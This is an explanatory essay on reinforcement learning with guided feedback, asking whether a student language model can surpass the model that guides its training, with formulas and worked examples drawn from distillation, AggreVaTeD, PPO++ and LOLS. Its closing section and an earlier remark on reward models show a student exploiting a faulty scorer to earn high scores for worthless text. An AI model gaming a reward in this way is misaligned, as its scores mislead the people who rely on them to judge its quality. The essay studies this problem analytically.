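# Reinforcement learning from guided feedback: can a language model surpass the model that guides its training?

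## What a guide supplies, and what it means to surpass it

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions well. For this they need someone or something to write good answers for the model or tell its good answers from its bad ones. People can do that work, and so can another language model. The helping model is the guide and the model in training is the student. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) gave the name reinforcement learning with guided feedback (RLGF) to one family of such methods. In these methods the guide starts or completes the student's text, and the reward, the number that training is meant to raise, comes from another source.

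Whether the student can surpass its guide is disputed, but copying offers no general way to do so. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this for an ideal copier in *Transcendence*. Suppose several experts answer questions, each equally likely to answer any given one, and a student with unlimited data learns to reproduce their answers. The student then gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the student's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. With a single guide, the student's expected reward equals the guide's.

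Zhang and colleagues also proved an exception that requires no reward. Suppose a guide answers every question correctly 60% of the time and scatters its errors over many different wrong answers. A perfect copy of the guide is also right 60% of the time. Sampling the copy at a low temperature shifts probability towards the answers that are already most probable. In the limit of zero temperature, the copy always gives its most probable answer, which here is always right. The effect also appeared in chess, where models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data.

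The exception requires the guide's errors to be scattered across different wrong answers. If the guide gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, sampling at a low temperature reduces the success rate from 40% to zero. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this first route skill denoising and add two more, skill selection and skill generalization. They study these routes with simulated experts who each know different things. A student with a single guide has less of this diversity to learn from.

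### Policies, rewards and the formula for the best student

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answer $y$, which receives a reward $R(x,y)$, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to high reward.

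Usually the reward arrives only at the end of the text, so training needs a way to credit individual tokens. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward when policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward when token $a$ comes next and $\pi$ continues after it. Their difference is the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$. If a half-written solution leads to the right answer 40% of the time, and a particular next token raises that to 70%, the token has an advantage of 0.3. The advantage depends on which policy continues the text. A token that opens a difficult proof may have a high advantage when a skilled guide continues from it and a negative one when the student does.

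The standard algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the notation of *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ estimates the advantage of the token at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is that token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the text. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes any incentive to push the ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps each step small.

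For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking a number against an answer key. No such program exists for most writing, so developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the method that became standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked answers that the models had written. The team trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then used PPO to train the language model to score higher on it. People supplied both the examples and the judgments behind the reward, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a language model replaces the human judges, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

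A reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in a form equivalent to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores two points above another should win about 88% of their comparisons. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that the absolute level of a reward cannot be determined from pairwise data, because only differences between rewards count. The data record only how the judge ranked answers written by other people or models, not how well the judge could have written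 the answer.

Raising the reward model's score without restraint is risky, because the student may find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the student as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

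The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the student's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify moving a given distance from the reference, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes it.

This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero. That gives $r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$, and solving for $\pi$ yields

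$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$ the best policy is correct about 45% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ lets the student move further from its reference and concentrates it on the highest-reward answers that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "supported by the reference". If the reference gave the correct answer a probability of zero, no value of $\beta$ would help. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but training that samples a few answers per prompt may never sample one whose probability is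 one in a billion.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. So the change in a model's probabilities over training determines the reward it was trained on, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call the log-ratio, scaled by $\beta$, the implicit reward.

The optimum depends on the reference policy and the reward, not on how well the guide writes. A guide that correctly ranks answers that are better than its own can therefore, in principle, train a student to surpass it. If the guide misranks those answers, training will push the student toward the ones it wrongly favors, and more strongly when $\beta$ is small.

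### Four kinds of help

Guides differ in what they hand over, and the source of the reward changes with it.

| What the guide supplies | Who writes the text that the student trains on | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The guide | There is none; the guide's text is the target |
| Partial texts or continuations | Guide and student, in turn | Outside the guide |
| Judgements | Usually the student or an earlier version of it | The guide, often through a reward model |
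| Token probabilities | Usually the student | The guide |

A student trained on the guide's example answers is in the position of the ideal copier. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), which trains models on a guide's synthetic data, lists among its limitations that the strategy is "inherently upper-bounded by the teacher's capability". In practice, developers often add a second source of information. If a developer uses an answer key to discard the guide's wrong answers, for example, the student copies a set of answers that is better than what the guide produces on its own.

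In RLGF, the guide can write the opening of an answer (the roll-in) for the student to finish, or complete a text that the student began (the roll-out). In both cases, something other than the guide scores the finished text. In one of Chang and colleagues' tasks, continuing film reviews, the scorer was a separate classifier of positive and negative sentiment. The guide therefore affects which texts the student learns from, but not how those texts are scored.

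When the guide supplies judgements, the roles reverse, and the student writes while the guide compares or grades the outputs. A reward model fitted to those judgements then provides the reward signal for training. This process includes no independent check on quality unless someone adds one.

Token probabilities are the least intuitive kind of help. In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer and the guide, without writing anything, assigns a probability to each token the student chose. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. At any given point in the text the method amounts to a policy-gradient update, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, in which the advantage of a token is

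$$\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training raises the probability of tokens to which the guide assigns a higher probability than the student does. This has the form of reinforcement learning, but it trains the student to imitate the guide. If the reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{guide}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta$ is 1, the reference policy cancels out of the formula for the best student, and the optimum is the guide itself.

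The guide and the outside source are sometimes hard to separate. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes self-distillation, in which the guide is a version of the student with a worked solution or some feedback in its prompt. The reward still takes the form of the guide's token probabilities, but the information in it came from whoever wrote the solution. A student that improves this way has used outside help to surpass what it could do unaided.

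### Three meanings of "better"

The simplest way for a student to surpass its guide is to score higher, on average, on a measure that the guide had no part in. Li and colleagues use contest mathematics, drawing 16 solutions to each problem and averaging the accuracy. Students sometimes pass this test even under distillation. *Dr. OPD* (2026), which modifies the method, reports that a student of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 35.0 on mathematics, above its guide of 4 billion. In the same paper, ordinary distillation brought students the size of their guide close to its score or slightly above it. These results do not contradict the cancellation above, which describes the end point of perfect training. Real training stops somewhere short of that point, where the student can happen to score higher than its guide. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned something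 its guide lacked.

A different claim is that the guide itself rates the student's answers above its own. Training on the guide's judgements optimises for this, so success mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. How much more it shows depends on whether other judges agree. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same problem with human judges. Their labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but labelers from the same pool had produced the training comparisons. Labelers who had contributed no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, which makes the result more convincing.

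A guide can also give higher scores to answers that are more often wrong. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) used a guide's likelihood to select rewritten answers and found a rank correlation of −0.41 between that likelihood and correctness on those rewrites.

The most demanding sense of surpassing a guide is solving problems that the guide never solves. A higher average score is not enough to show this, since a student may earn it just by answering more reliably the problems the guide can already solve. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), one guide solved 59.5% of problems on a single attempt and 86.9% when one success among many attempts was enough. The second figure is a form of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. A student that solved 65% on a single attempt would beat this guide on average but might still solve nothing new. The distilled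 students in the same experiments improved mainly on problems they could already solve at least some of the time.

A claim that a student solves problems its guide never solves also needs to state how many attempts the guide was given, because a guide that fails a problem in 16 attempts may solve it in a thousand. The more attempts the guide has failed, the stronger the claim, but in distillation the guide may not have attempted the problem at all. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) notes as a basic limitation that the guide only scores the student's text, so the training procedure never tests whether the guide could have solved the problem.

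### Where the student starts

A student may begin below its guide, level with it or above it, and the same final score means something different in each case. Li and colleagues measure progress with a gap recovery rate,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{guide's accuracy}-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

If the student starts below the guide, a rate of 0 means it has made no progress, 1 means it matches the guide, and anything above 1 means it surpasses the guide. If the student starts level with the guide, the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined. If it starts above the guide, a rate of 1 means it has fallen to the guide's level.

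Li and colleagues produced such a fall with JustRL-1.5B, a model that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics than its earlier version. They used that earlier version as the guide. The student wrote the text, and the guide's token probabilities supplied the reward. The student fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning. They then tried a 7-billion-parameter guide from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student. The student fell to about the same level again, so the guide's better benchmark score did not make it a better source of reward.

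Starting above the guide is a poor test of surpassing it, since the student could pass without changing. Such experiments can instead test whether guidance adds to what the student already has or erases it. Starting level with the guide is also a weak test, because any real gain in reward puts the student ahead. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the guide is the same fine-tuned model the student starts from, sampled in a particular way. The useful comparison there is with an identical student trained on the same outside reward without the guide.

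Surpassing the guide is more informative when the student starts below it, because the student must first close the gap. How surprising the result is then depends on the source of the reward. If the reward came from an answer key, the student had access to information that the guide may have lacked. If it came from the guide, the improvement has to come from the guide being better at judging answers than at writing them, or from abilities the student already had. Larger students complicate this further, since a large student may score below a small guide only because nobody has yet trained it on the task.

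The student must also have room to improve. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, the student could already solve 684 of 800 sampled problems unaided, so even a guide with the full solutions could add little. Whether a student is above or below its guide is also an average over prompts. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* observes that a guide's superiority varies from prompt to prompt and can disappear as the student improves. A student that starts well below its guide overall may therefore already be ahead of it on some problems.

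## The argument for surpassing a guide that completes the student's text

In RLGF the guide writes text but does not grade it, so the quality of its writing does not limit the reward the student can earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this limit either, so anyone arguing for RLGF has to show what the guide adds. Chang and colleagues argue that the guide helps in two ways. It finishes texts that the student began, which gives the student a way to do at least as well as the guide. It also begins texts that the student finishes, which lets the student practise from promising openings that the student would seldom write alone.

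### Who begins a text and who finishes it

Both kinds of help rely on properties of text that most reinforcement learning problems lack. A program can cut a text at any token and have any model continue from there, any number of times, whereas a robot that has fallen over cannot go back to the moment before the fall. The result of adding a token is also certain, since the new state is just the old text plus that token.

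The switch from roll-in to roll-out happens at a sampled point in the text. The reward always comes from outside the guide, and training updates only the student.

| Algorithm | Who writes the roll-in | Who writes the roll-out | Whose advantage trains the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Student | Student | The student's |
| PPO++ | Sometimes the guide, otherwise the student | Student | The student's |
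| AggreVaTeD | The student, with some roll-ins from the guide | Guide | The guide's |
| D²LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD, then as in PPO++ | Guide, then student | The guide's, then the student's |

In ordinary PPO, the student writes the whole text. PPO++ changes only the starting points. With a fixed probability (0.2 in the film-review experiments), the guide writes the roll-in and the student continues from a point along it. A separate value network learns to predict the reward the student will earn from each point. Training uses these predictions to compute the student's advantages for the usual PPO update.

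AggreVaTeD reverses this order. The student writes an opening, the guide completes it, and the score of the full text measures how good a starting point the opening was for the guide. The value network learns to predict the reward when the guide continues, and the PPO update raises the probability of tokens with a positive guide advantage. The guide has to supply only text, so it could be a model that can only be queried, or a human expert.

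Whereas on-policy distillation raises the probability of tokens that the guide is likely to write, AggreVaTeD raises the probability of tokens after which the guide's completions receive more reward, and these may be tokens that the guide itself seldom writes.

D²LOLS (Direct and Differentiable Locally Optimal Learning to Search) runs AggreVaTeD for a set number of iterations and PPO++ for the rest.

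### Why the guide's advantage is enough to match the guide

The argument rests on an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for reinforcement learning in general. It now goes by the name of the performance difference lemma. Write $\pi$ for the student, $g$ for the guide, $s_h$ for the prompt plus the first $h$ tokens, and $H$ for the length of the text. Then

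$$V^{\pi}(x)-V^{g}(x)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_h,a_h\sim\pi}\left[A^{g}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The student's lead over the guide equals the sum of the guide's advantages at the tokens the student writes, averaged over the student's own texts. Kakade and Langford worked with endless tasks in which later rewards count for less. *Performance Difference Lemma*, a course note on Wen Sun's website, leaves the fixed-length version as an exercise.

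For text with a single reward at the end, the exercise is short. Let the student write a whole text $y$, and after every token work out the average reward if the guide took over at that point. Before the first token, that figure is $V^{g}(x)$. After the last token nothing remains to write, so it is the actual reward $R(x,y)$. In between, token $a_h$ changes the figure from $V^{g}(s_h)$ to $V^{g}(s_{h+1})$. Because adding a token has a certain result, $V^{g}(s_{h+1})$ is the same thing as $Q^{g}(s_h,a_h)$, and the change is exactly the advantage $A^{g}(s_h,a_h)$. Adding up the changes gives

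$$R(x,y)-V^{g}(x)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}A^{g}(s_h,a_h)$$

for every single text, and averaging over the student's texts gives the lemma.

At any prefix, the guide's advantages average to zero when weighted by the guide's probabilities, because $V^{g}$ is the average of $Q^{g}$. So at least one token has an advantage of zero or more. If the student always chooses the token with the highest guide advantage, the advantages it adds up are never negative, so its value cannot be lower than the guide's. Its value is strictly higher if it ever reaches a prefix where the guide sometimes picks a token worse than the best one, which a guide that samples tokens at random does constantly.

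In a small example, the text has two tokens. The guide first writes $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. After $a$, it is equally likely to write an ending with reward 0.7 or one with reward 0.5. After $b$, it writes an ending with reward 1.0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise one with reward 0. The guide's average reward is therefore 0.6 after $a$, 0.3 after $b$, and 0.45 overall.

The first token $a$ has a guide advantage of $0.6-0.45=0.15$, and $b$ has $-0.15$. After $a$, the better ending has an advantage of $0.7-0.6=0.1$. The AggreVaTeD student writes $a$ and then the better ending, so by the lemma its reward is the guide's expected reward plus these two advantages, $0.45+0.15+0.10=0.70$.

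The student has beaten its guide on average without writing anything new, since the text with reward 0.7 already makes up a quarter of the guide's output. Over longer texts, the same token-by-token choice can produce texts the guide almost never writes. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, the guide gets each right half the time, and the reward is the share of steps that are right. The guide averages 0.5 and writes a perfect text about once in a million attempts. Every correct step has a positive advantage, so the student learns all 20. If only a perfect text earned a reward, the correct first step would still have a positive advantage, but it would be about a millionth, too small to detect with any feasible amount of sampling.

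Because this method also uses the reward, it can work where low-temperature sampling fails, which is when the guide's most likely answer is wrong. If a single token decides the answer and the guide is right 40% of the time, the right token has a guide advantage of $+0.6$, so the student learns to write it even though the guide gives another token a higher probability.

### The guarantee and its two error terms

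A real student cannot pick the best token separately for each prefix, because one network with shared weights has to serve them all. Chang and colleagues handle this by defining, for the student $\pi^t$ at iteration $t$, the average guide advantage that some policy $\pi$ would collect at the prefixes $\pi^t$ visits:

$$\ell_t(\pi)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^t}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_h)\,A^{g}(s_h,a)\Big].$$

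The prefixes $s_h$ come from the texts of $\pi^t$, and $\pi$ chooses only the next token. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the student's network can represent, the two error terms over $T$ iterations are

$$\epsilon_{\text{class}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t(\pi),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{regret}}=\epsilon_{\text{class}}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t(\pi^t).$$

The class term is the most that any single policy in the set could have collected with hindsight. The regret is how far the actual sequence of students fell short of that.

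By the lemma, $H\,\ell_t(\pi^t)$ is exactly the lead of student $\pi^t$ over the guide. So the average lead across all iterations is $H(\epsilon_{\text{class}}-\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$, and at least one of the students must do as well as the average. If the regret shrinks to zero with more training, then for some iteration $t$

$$V^{\pi^t}\ \ge\ V^{g}+H\,\epsilon_{\text{class}}.$$

In the two-token example, a student that has settled on $a$ and the better ending collects 0.15 and 0.10 over two steps. The class term is then 0.125, and the guaranteed lead is 0.25.

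The class term cannot be negative when $\Pi$ contains the guide, because the guide's average advantage over itself is zero. The natural case, according to Chang and colleagues, is a student and guide with the same architecture. If the student is much smaller than its guide, the class term may be negative, and the inequality then allows the student to finish below the guide. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the student could already represent everything its guide does, and this is also when surpassing the guide is least surprising.

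Two papers developed this guarantee. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) for learners that copy an expert, such as a robot learning to drive. It was designed to fix a flaw in methods that count every disagreement with the expert equally. Under such a count, a learner near a cliff can score well by driving straight off, because the expert goes straight from then on and is easy to match. In AggreVaTe, the learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and the algorithm records the eventual penalty.

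Ross and Bagnell bounded the learner's total cost by the expert's cost plus $T(\epsilon_{\text{class}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$ and a term that fades with training, where $T$ is the number of decisions in a run. Their class term compares the learner with the best possible action in every state, so it can only raise the bound. The bound therefore shows only that the learner comes close to the expert. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) instead compares the learner with the expert's own choices. Whenever those choices can be improved, the class term becomes an amount by which the learner beats the expert.

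Sun and colleagues also replaced AggreVaTe's classifier with a neural network trained by gradient steps, and added a D, for "differentiable", to the name. They tested it on simulated control tasks where the simulator supplied the reward and the experts had been trained by reinforcement learning. The learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link arm, and by 5.4% at making a two-legged figure walk. It reached 97% of the expert's score on a one-legged hopper and also in parsing handwritten algebra, where the expert was built from the correct answers and so could not be surpassed. All these figures are for the best policy so far, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers some iteration but not necessarily the last.

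They acknowledged that the proof that regret vanishes does not cover neural networks. It requires a loss that is convex in whatever training adjusts, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The link between lead and regret still holds exactly for a language model, but nobody has proved that the regret goes to zero.

### What the guide's continuations hide

The best policy in the two-token example writes $b$, then the ending worth 1.0. The lemma also holds for this text, since $0.45-0.15+0.70=1.0$, but the guide's advantage at the first step is negative. An AggreVaTeD student therefore learns to avoid $b$, because the guide usually fails to follow it with the best ending, and further training on the guide's advantage won't change that. To learn to write $b$, the student needs a training signal based on the value of $b$ under a better policy than the guide. Chang and colleagues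 accept that the guide's performance limits AggreVaTeD by design, even though the student can outperform the guide.

A guide that is far better than the student misleads in the opposite direction. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with two roads to a goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a long safe one. The expert drives the ridge quickly, so heading for it has a low expected cost when the expert takes over. The learner therefore heads for the ridge even if none of its available policies can stay on it, and it falls off, although it could have managed the long road. Similarly, a language model may learn to start a difficult proof in a way that its guide can finish but it cannot. The class term of the guarantee becomes unfavourable in this case, but the algorithm cannot avoid the problem.

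The same feature makes a guide valuable. Sun and colleagues analyse a binary tree of choices with $S$ states and a loss at each leaf. Over $N$ attempts, the total shortfall of any reinforcement learning algorithm grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{SN}$. With exact values from an optimal expert, AggreVaTe keeps the shortfall to the order of $\ln S$. With a single comparison at the root, the learner finds which half of the tree holds the best leaf and never has to search the other half. With a flawed guide, that comparison can lead the learner to discard the half with the best leaf, as happens with $b$.

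### Starting from the guide's openings

The student can learn the worth of $b$ only by continuing from $b$ itself. Kakade and Langford explained why it may never do so under ordinary policy-gradient training, the family to which PPO belongs. Such training weights each improvement by how often the current policy visits the state where the improvement applies. In one of their examples, an agent on a line of 50 states has two actions that lead away from the goal and one that leads towards it. If it chooses at random, it needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then it has no gradient to follow. In another, an agent learns to keep collecting a modest reward in one state, and its visits to the other, more important state fall from 20% of the time to one in ten million, so progress stops for a very long time.

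Their remedy was a restart distribution, a set of starting points that the algorithm may choose. They suggested basing the choice on prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go. In PPO++, the guide's roll-ins provide this kind of knowledge.

After training with AggreVaTeD, the student earns 0.7 through $a$. If it would still finish $b$ as badly as the guide does, $b$ is worth 0.3 to it, so training only on its own texts favors $a$. In PPO++, the guide writes a fifth of the roll-ins, and half of its texts begin with $b$. If training cuts each text after the first token, the student therefore continues from $b$ in one text in ten. In those texts, the good ending has an advantage of $+0.7$ for the student, and its probability rises. Once the student finds that ending more than 70% of the time, $b$ becomes the better first token. When the student always finds it, $b$ has an advantage of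 $+0.3$ over $a$, and the student can learn to earn 1.0 by choosing $b$.

The last step still requires the student to write $b$ occasionally when it starts from the bare prompt. Kakade and Langford's algorithm ensures this by trying actions uniformly at random. PPO++, which works with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, relies on the student's own sampling instead. In an example this small, plain PPO could also find $b$ if the student began as a copy of the guide, because the student would write $b$ half the time at first. The guide's openings matter more when the student has drifted away from them. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the guide is the student's own starting model, so the student could once have written the same openings itself. They are useful because the guide keeps supplying them after the student has stopped writing them.

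The formal result uses the lemma with the student in the guide's place. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and let $d^{*}$ and $d^{g}$ be the distributions of prefixes in its texts and in the guide's. Then

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ H\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}\left[\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The student trails the best policy only if it has large advantages left to exploit at the prefixes where the best policy goes. Training drives these advantages down at the prefixes that appear in training, which are different ones. A prefix that the best policy visits a hundred times as often as training does can hide a hundred times the shortfall. Chang and colleagues state the result for training that starts half the time from the guide's prefixes. If the student's best remaining advantage averages at most $\epsilon$ over the resulting texts, then

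$$V^{\pi}\ \ge\ V^{*}-O\!\left(H^{2}\,\max_{s}\frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{g}(s)}\;\epsilon\right).$$

One factor of $H$ comes from summing over $H$ tokens. The other arises because, after each restart, the student wrote most of the prefixes in the training text.

Unlike the AggreVaTeD guarantee, this bound compares the student with the best possible policy and does not include the guide's reward. The guide affects the bound only through the ratio, which measures how well the guide's prefixes cover those of the best policy. In the two-token example, the best policy always writes $b$ and the guide writes it half the time, so the ratio is 2. If the guide wrote $b$ once in a thousand texts, the ratio would be 1,000, and if it never wrote $b$, the bound would guarantee nothing.

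The ratio is a serious weakness for long texts. Suppose the best policy always writes one particular text, and the guide gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, which is a generous assumption. After 50 tokens, roughly the longest text in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the guide's probability for the prefix is about 0.005 and the ratio is near 200. After 500 tokens the ratio exceeds $10^{22}$, and no realistic $\epsilon$ could compensate.

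The derivation still holds if any other policy replaces the best one. If that policy is the guide, the ratio is 1, so a PPO++ student that has exhausted its local improvements is also roughly as good as the guide or better. For long texts, the bound implies that the student performs near or above the level of the best policy that stays close to the guide's openings. That level may be well above the guide's and still far from the optimum.

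### Why the older mixture can fail

The idea of using both kinds of roll-out came from work on parsing and tagging sentences. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Kai-Wei Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) asked whether a learner could improve on a poor teacher, which they called the reference policy. (Jonathan Chang led the 2023 paper.) In their algorithm, Locally Optimal Learning to Search (LOLS), the learner writes the roll-in, and the algorithm picks at random whether the reference or the learner completes it.

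They tested six combinations of roll-in and roll-out on dependency parsing, the task of linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They calculated the loss from an annotated collection of newspaper sentences, so it did not depend on the teacher. The figures below give the percentage of words linked correctly by learners that produced their own roll-ins.

| Reference policy | Reference completes | Coin toss | Learner completes |
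|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary legal moves | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The coin toss barely hurts performance when the reference is excellent, and it keeps the learner from failing when the reference is useless. Even with a reference that moves arbitrarily, the coin toss did better than having the learner complete everything itself.

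The same experiments count against PPO++'s use of roll-ins by the reference, which mostly did worse. When an optimal reference wrote the roll-in and also completed the sentence, the score fell from 90.7 to 87.2. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also constructed small cases in which such a learner never sees the states that its own mistakes lead to, and so never learns to recover from them. PPO++ avoids the extreme version of this problem because the student writes most roll-ins and every roll-out.

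Their theorem for LOLS bounds a weighted sum of how far the learner falls short of the reference and how far it falls short of what it could achieve by changing a single decision. So the learner either keeps up with the reference and is nearly locally optimal, in that no single change of decision would help it much, or it beats the reference by a good margin. The bound contains a remainder that need not vanish with more data, because LOLS trains the learner to choose the action at each state that is best for the average of the two roll-out policies, while the theorem would need the best action for each policy separately.

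In the notation of Chang and colleagues' 2023 paper, LOLS trains the student on $\alpha A^{\pi}+(1-\alpha)A^{g}$. Suppose the student in the two-token example has learned to finish both $a$ and $b$ perfectly but still writes $a$. Then $b$ scores 0.3 higher than $a$ if the student finishes the text, but 0.3 lower if the guide does. The mixture therefore ranks $b$ above $a$ only when $\alpha$ is more than one half. At one half the two signals cancel, and below it the student stays at 0.7 permanently, even though it could score higher by writing $b$. Both estimates are correct, so more samples would measure the conflict between them more precisely but not remove it.

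D²LOLS removes the conflict by using the two signals one after the other. The student first follows the guide's advantage and reaches 0.7. It then follows its own advantage, using the guide's openings to widen the search. Chang and colleagues argue that if each later update improves the student, the result is at least as good as the guide and locally optimal.

Kakade and Langford proved steady improvement for conservative policy iteration, which blends a small share of a better policy into the current one at every step. The experiments in the 2023 paper use PPO, which is also designed to change the policy in small steps, but the proof does not cover it.

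Moreover, that proof shows improvement in the reward averaged over the mixed starting points, but the student will eventually face bare prompts. Kakade and Langford concluded that, in general, not every update can improve both. Chang and colleagues' remark that PPO++ "never underperforms PPO" is therefore an expectation that no theorem supports. The expectation that the student will reach the guide's level by the end of training is better supported, because the coverage bound, with the guide substituted for the best policy, applies to bare prompts.

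Reaching a local optimum may also take a very long time. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time can need on the order of $2^{T}$ updates for a sequence of $T$ decisions, even if it knows exactly how well every policy performs. Conservative policy iteration changes many decisions slightly and finds only an approximate optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, it stops after at most $72/\epsilon^{2}$ searches for a better policy, or 28,800 when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. This limit does not grow with the number of possible texts, but Kakade and Langford assumed that each search can find a policy close to the best available improvement.

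### A true reward from outside the guide

Some of the argument's assumptions are easy to meet with text. A program can restart from any prefix, and the guide can continue whatever the student has written, however odd. Other assumptions are matters of degree, such as how well the student's network can represent good choices, how completely training removes the regret, and how much of the range of good text the guide's openings cover. If these hold only roughly, the student's lead shrinks or the bound loosens.

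Chang and colleagues assume access to the ground-truth reward when they derive the AggreVaTeD guarantee. The algebra works for any scoring function, so if the scorer is faulty, every inequality still holds for the scores but may not hold for the quality those scores are meant to measure.

Suppose, in the two-token example, that the scorer gives 1.1 to the worthless ending after $b$ and scores everything else correctly. The guide's average score is then 1.07 after $b$ and 0.835 overall. An AggreVaTeD student learns to write $b$ followed by the worthless ending. It scores 1.1 and beats the guide by 0.265, as the lemma requires. But the true value of its text is zero, compared with 0.45 for the guide. PPO++ would do no better, because that text has the highest score available and the student can reach it directly from the guide's openings.

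A scorer that is independent of the guide can also make such errors, as a reward model trained on human comparisons does, but there is no particular reason for its errors to coincide with the guide's weaknesses. When the guide also supplies the reward, the same model that usually ends $b$ badly scores the ending, and the proof of improvement holds even if that score is wrong.

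## Experiments with guides that start or complete the student's text

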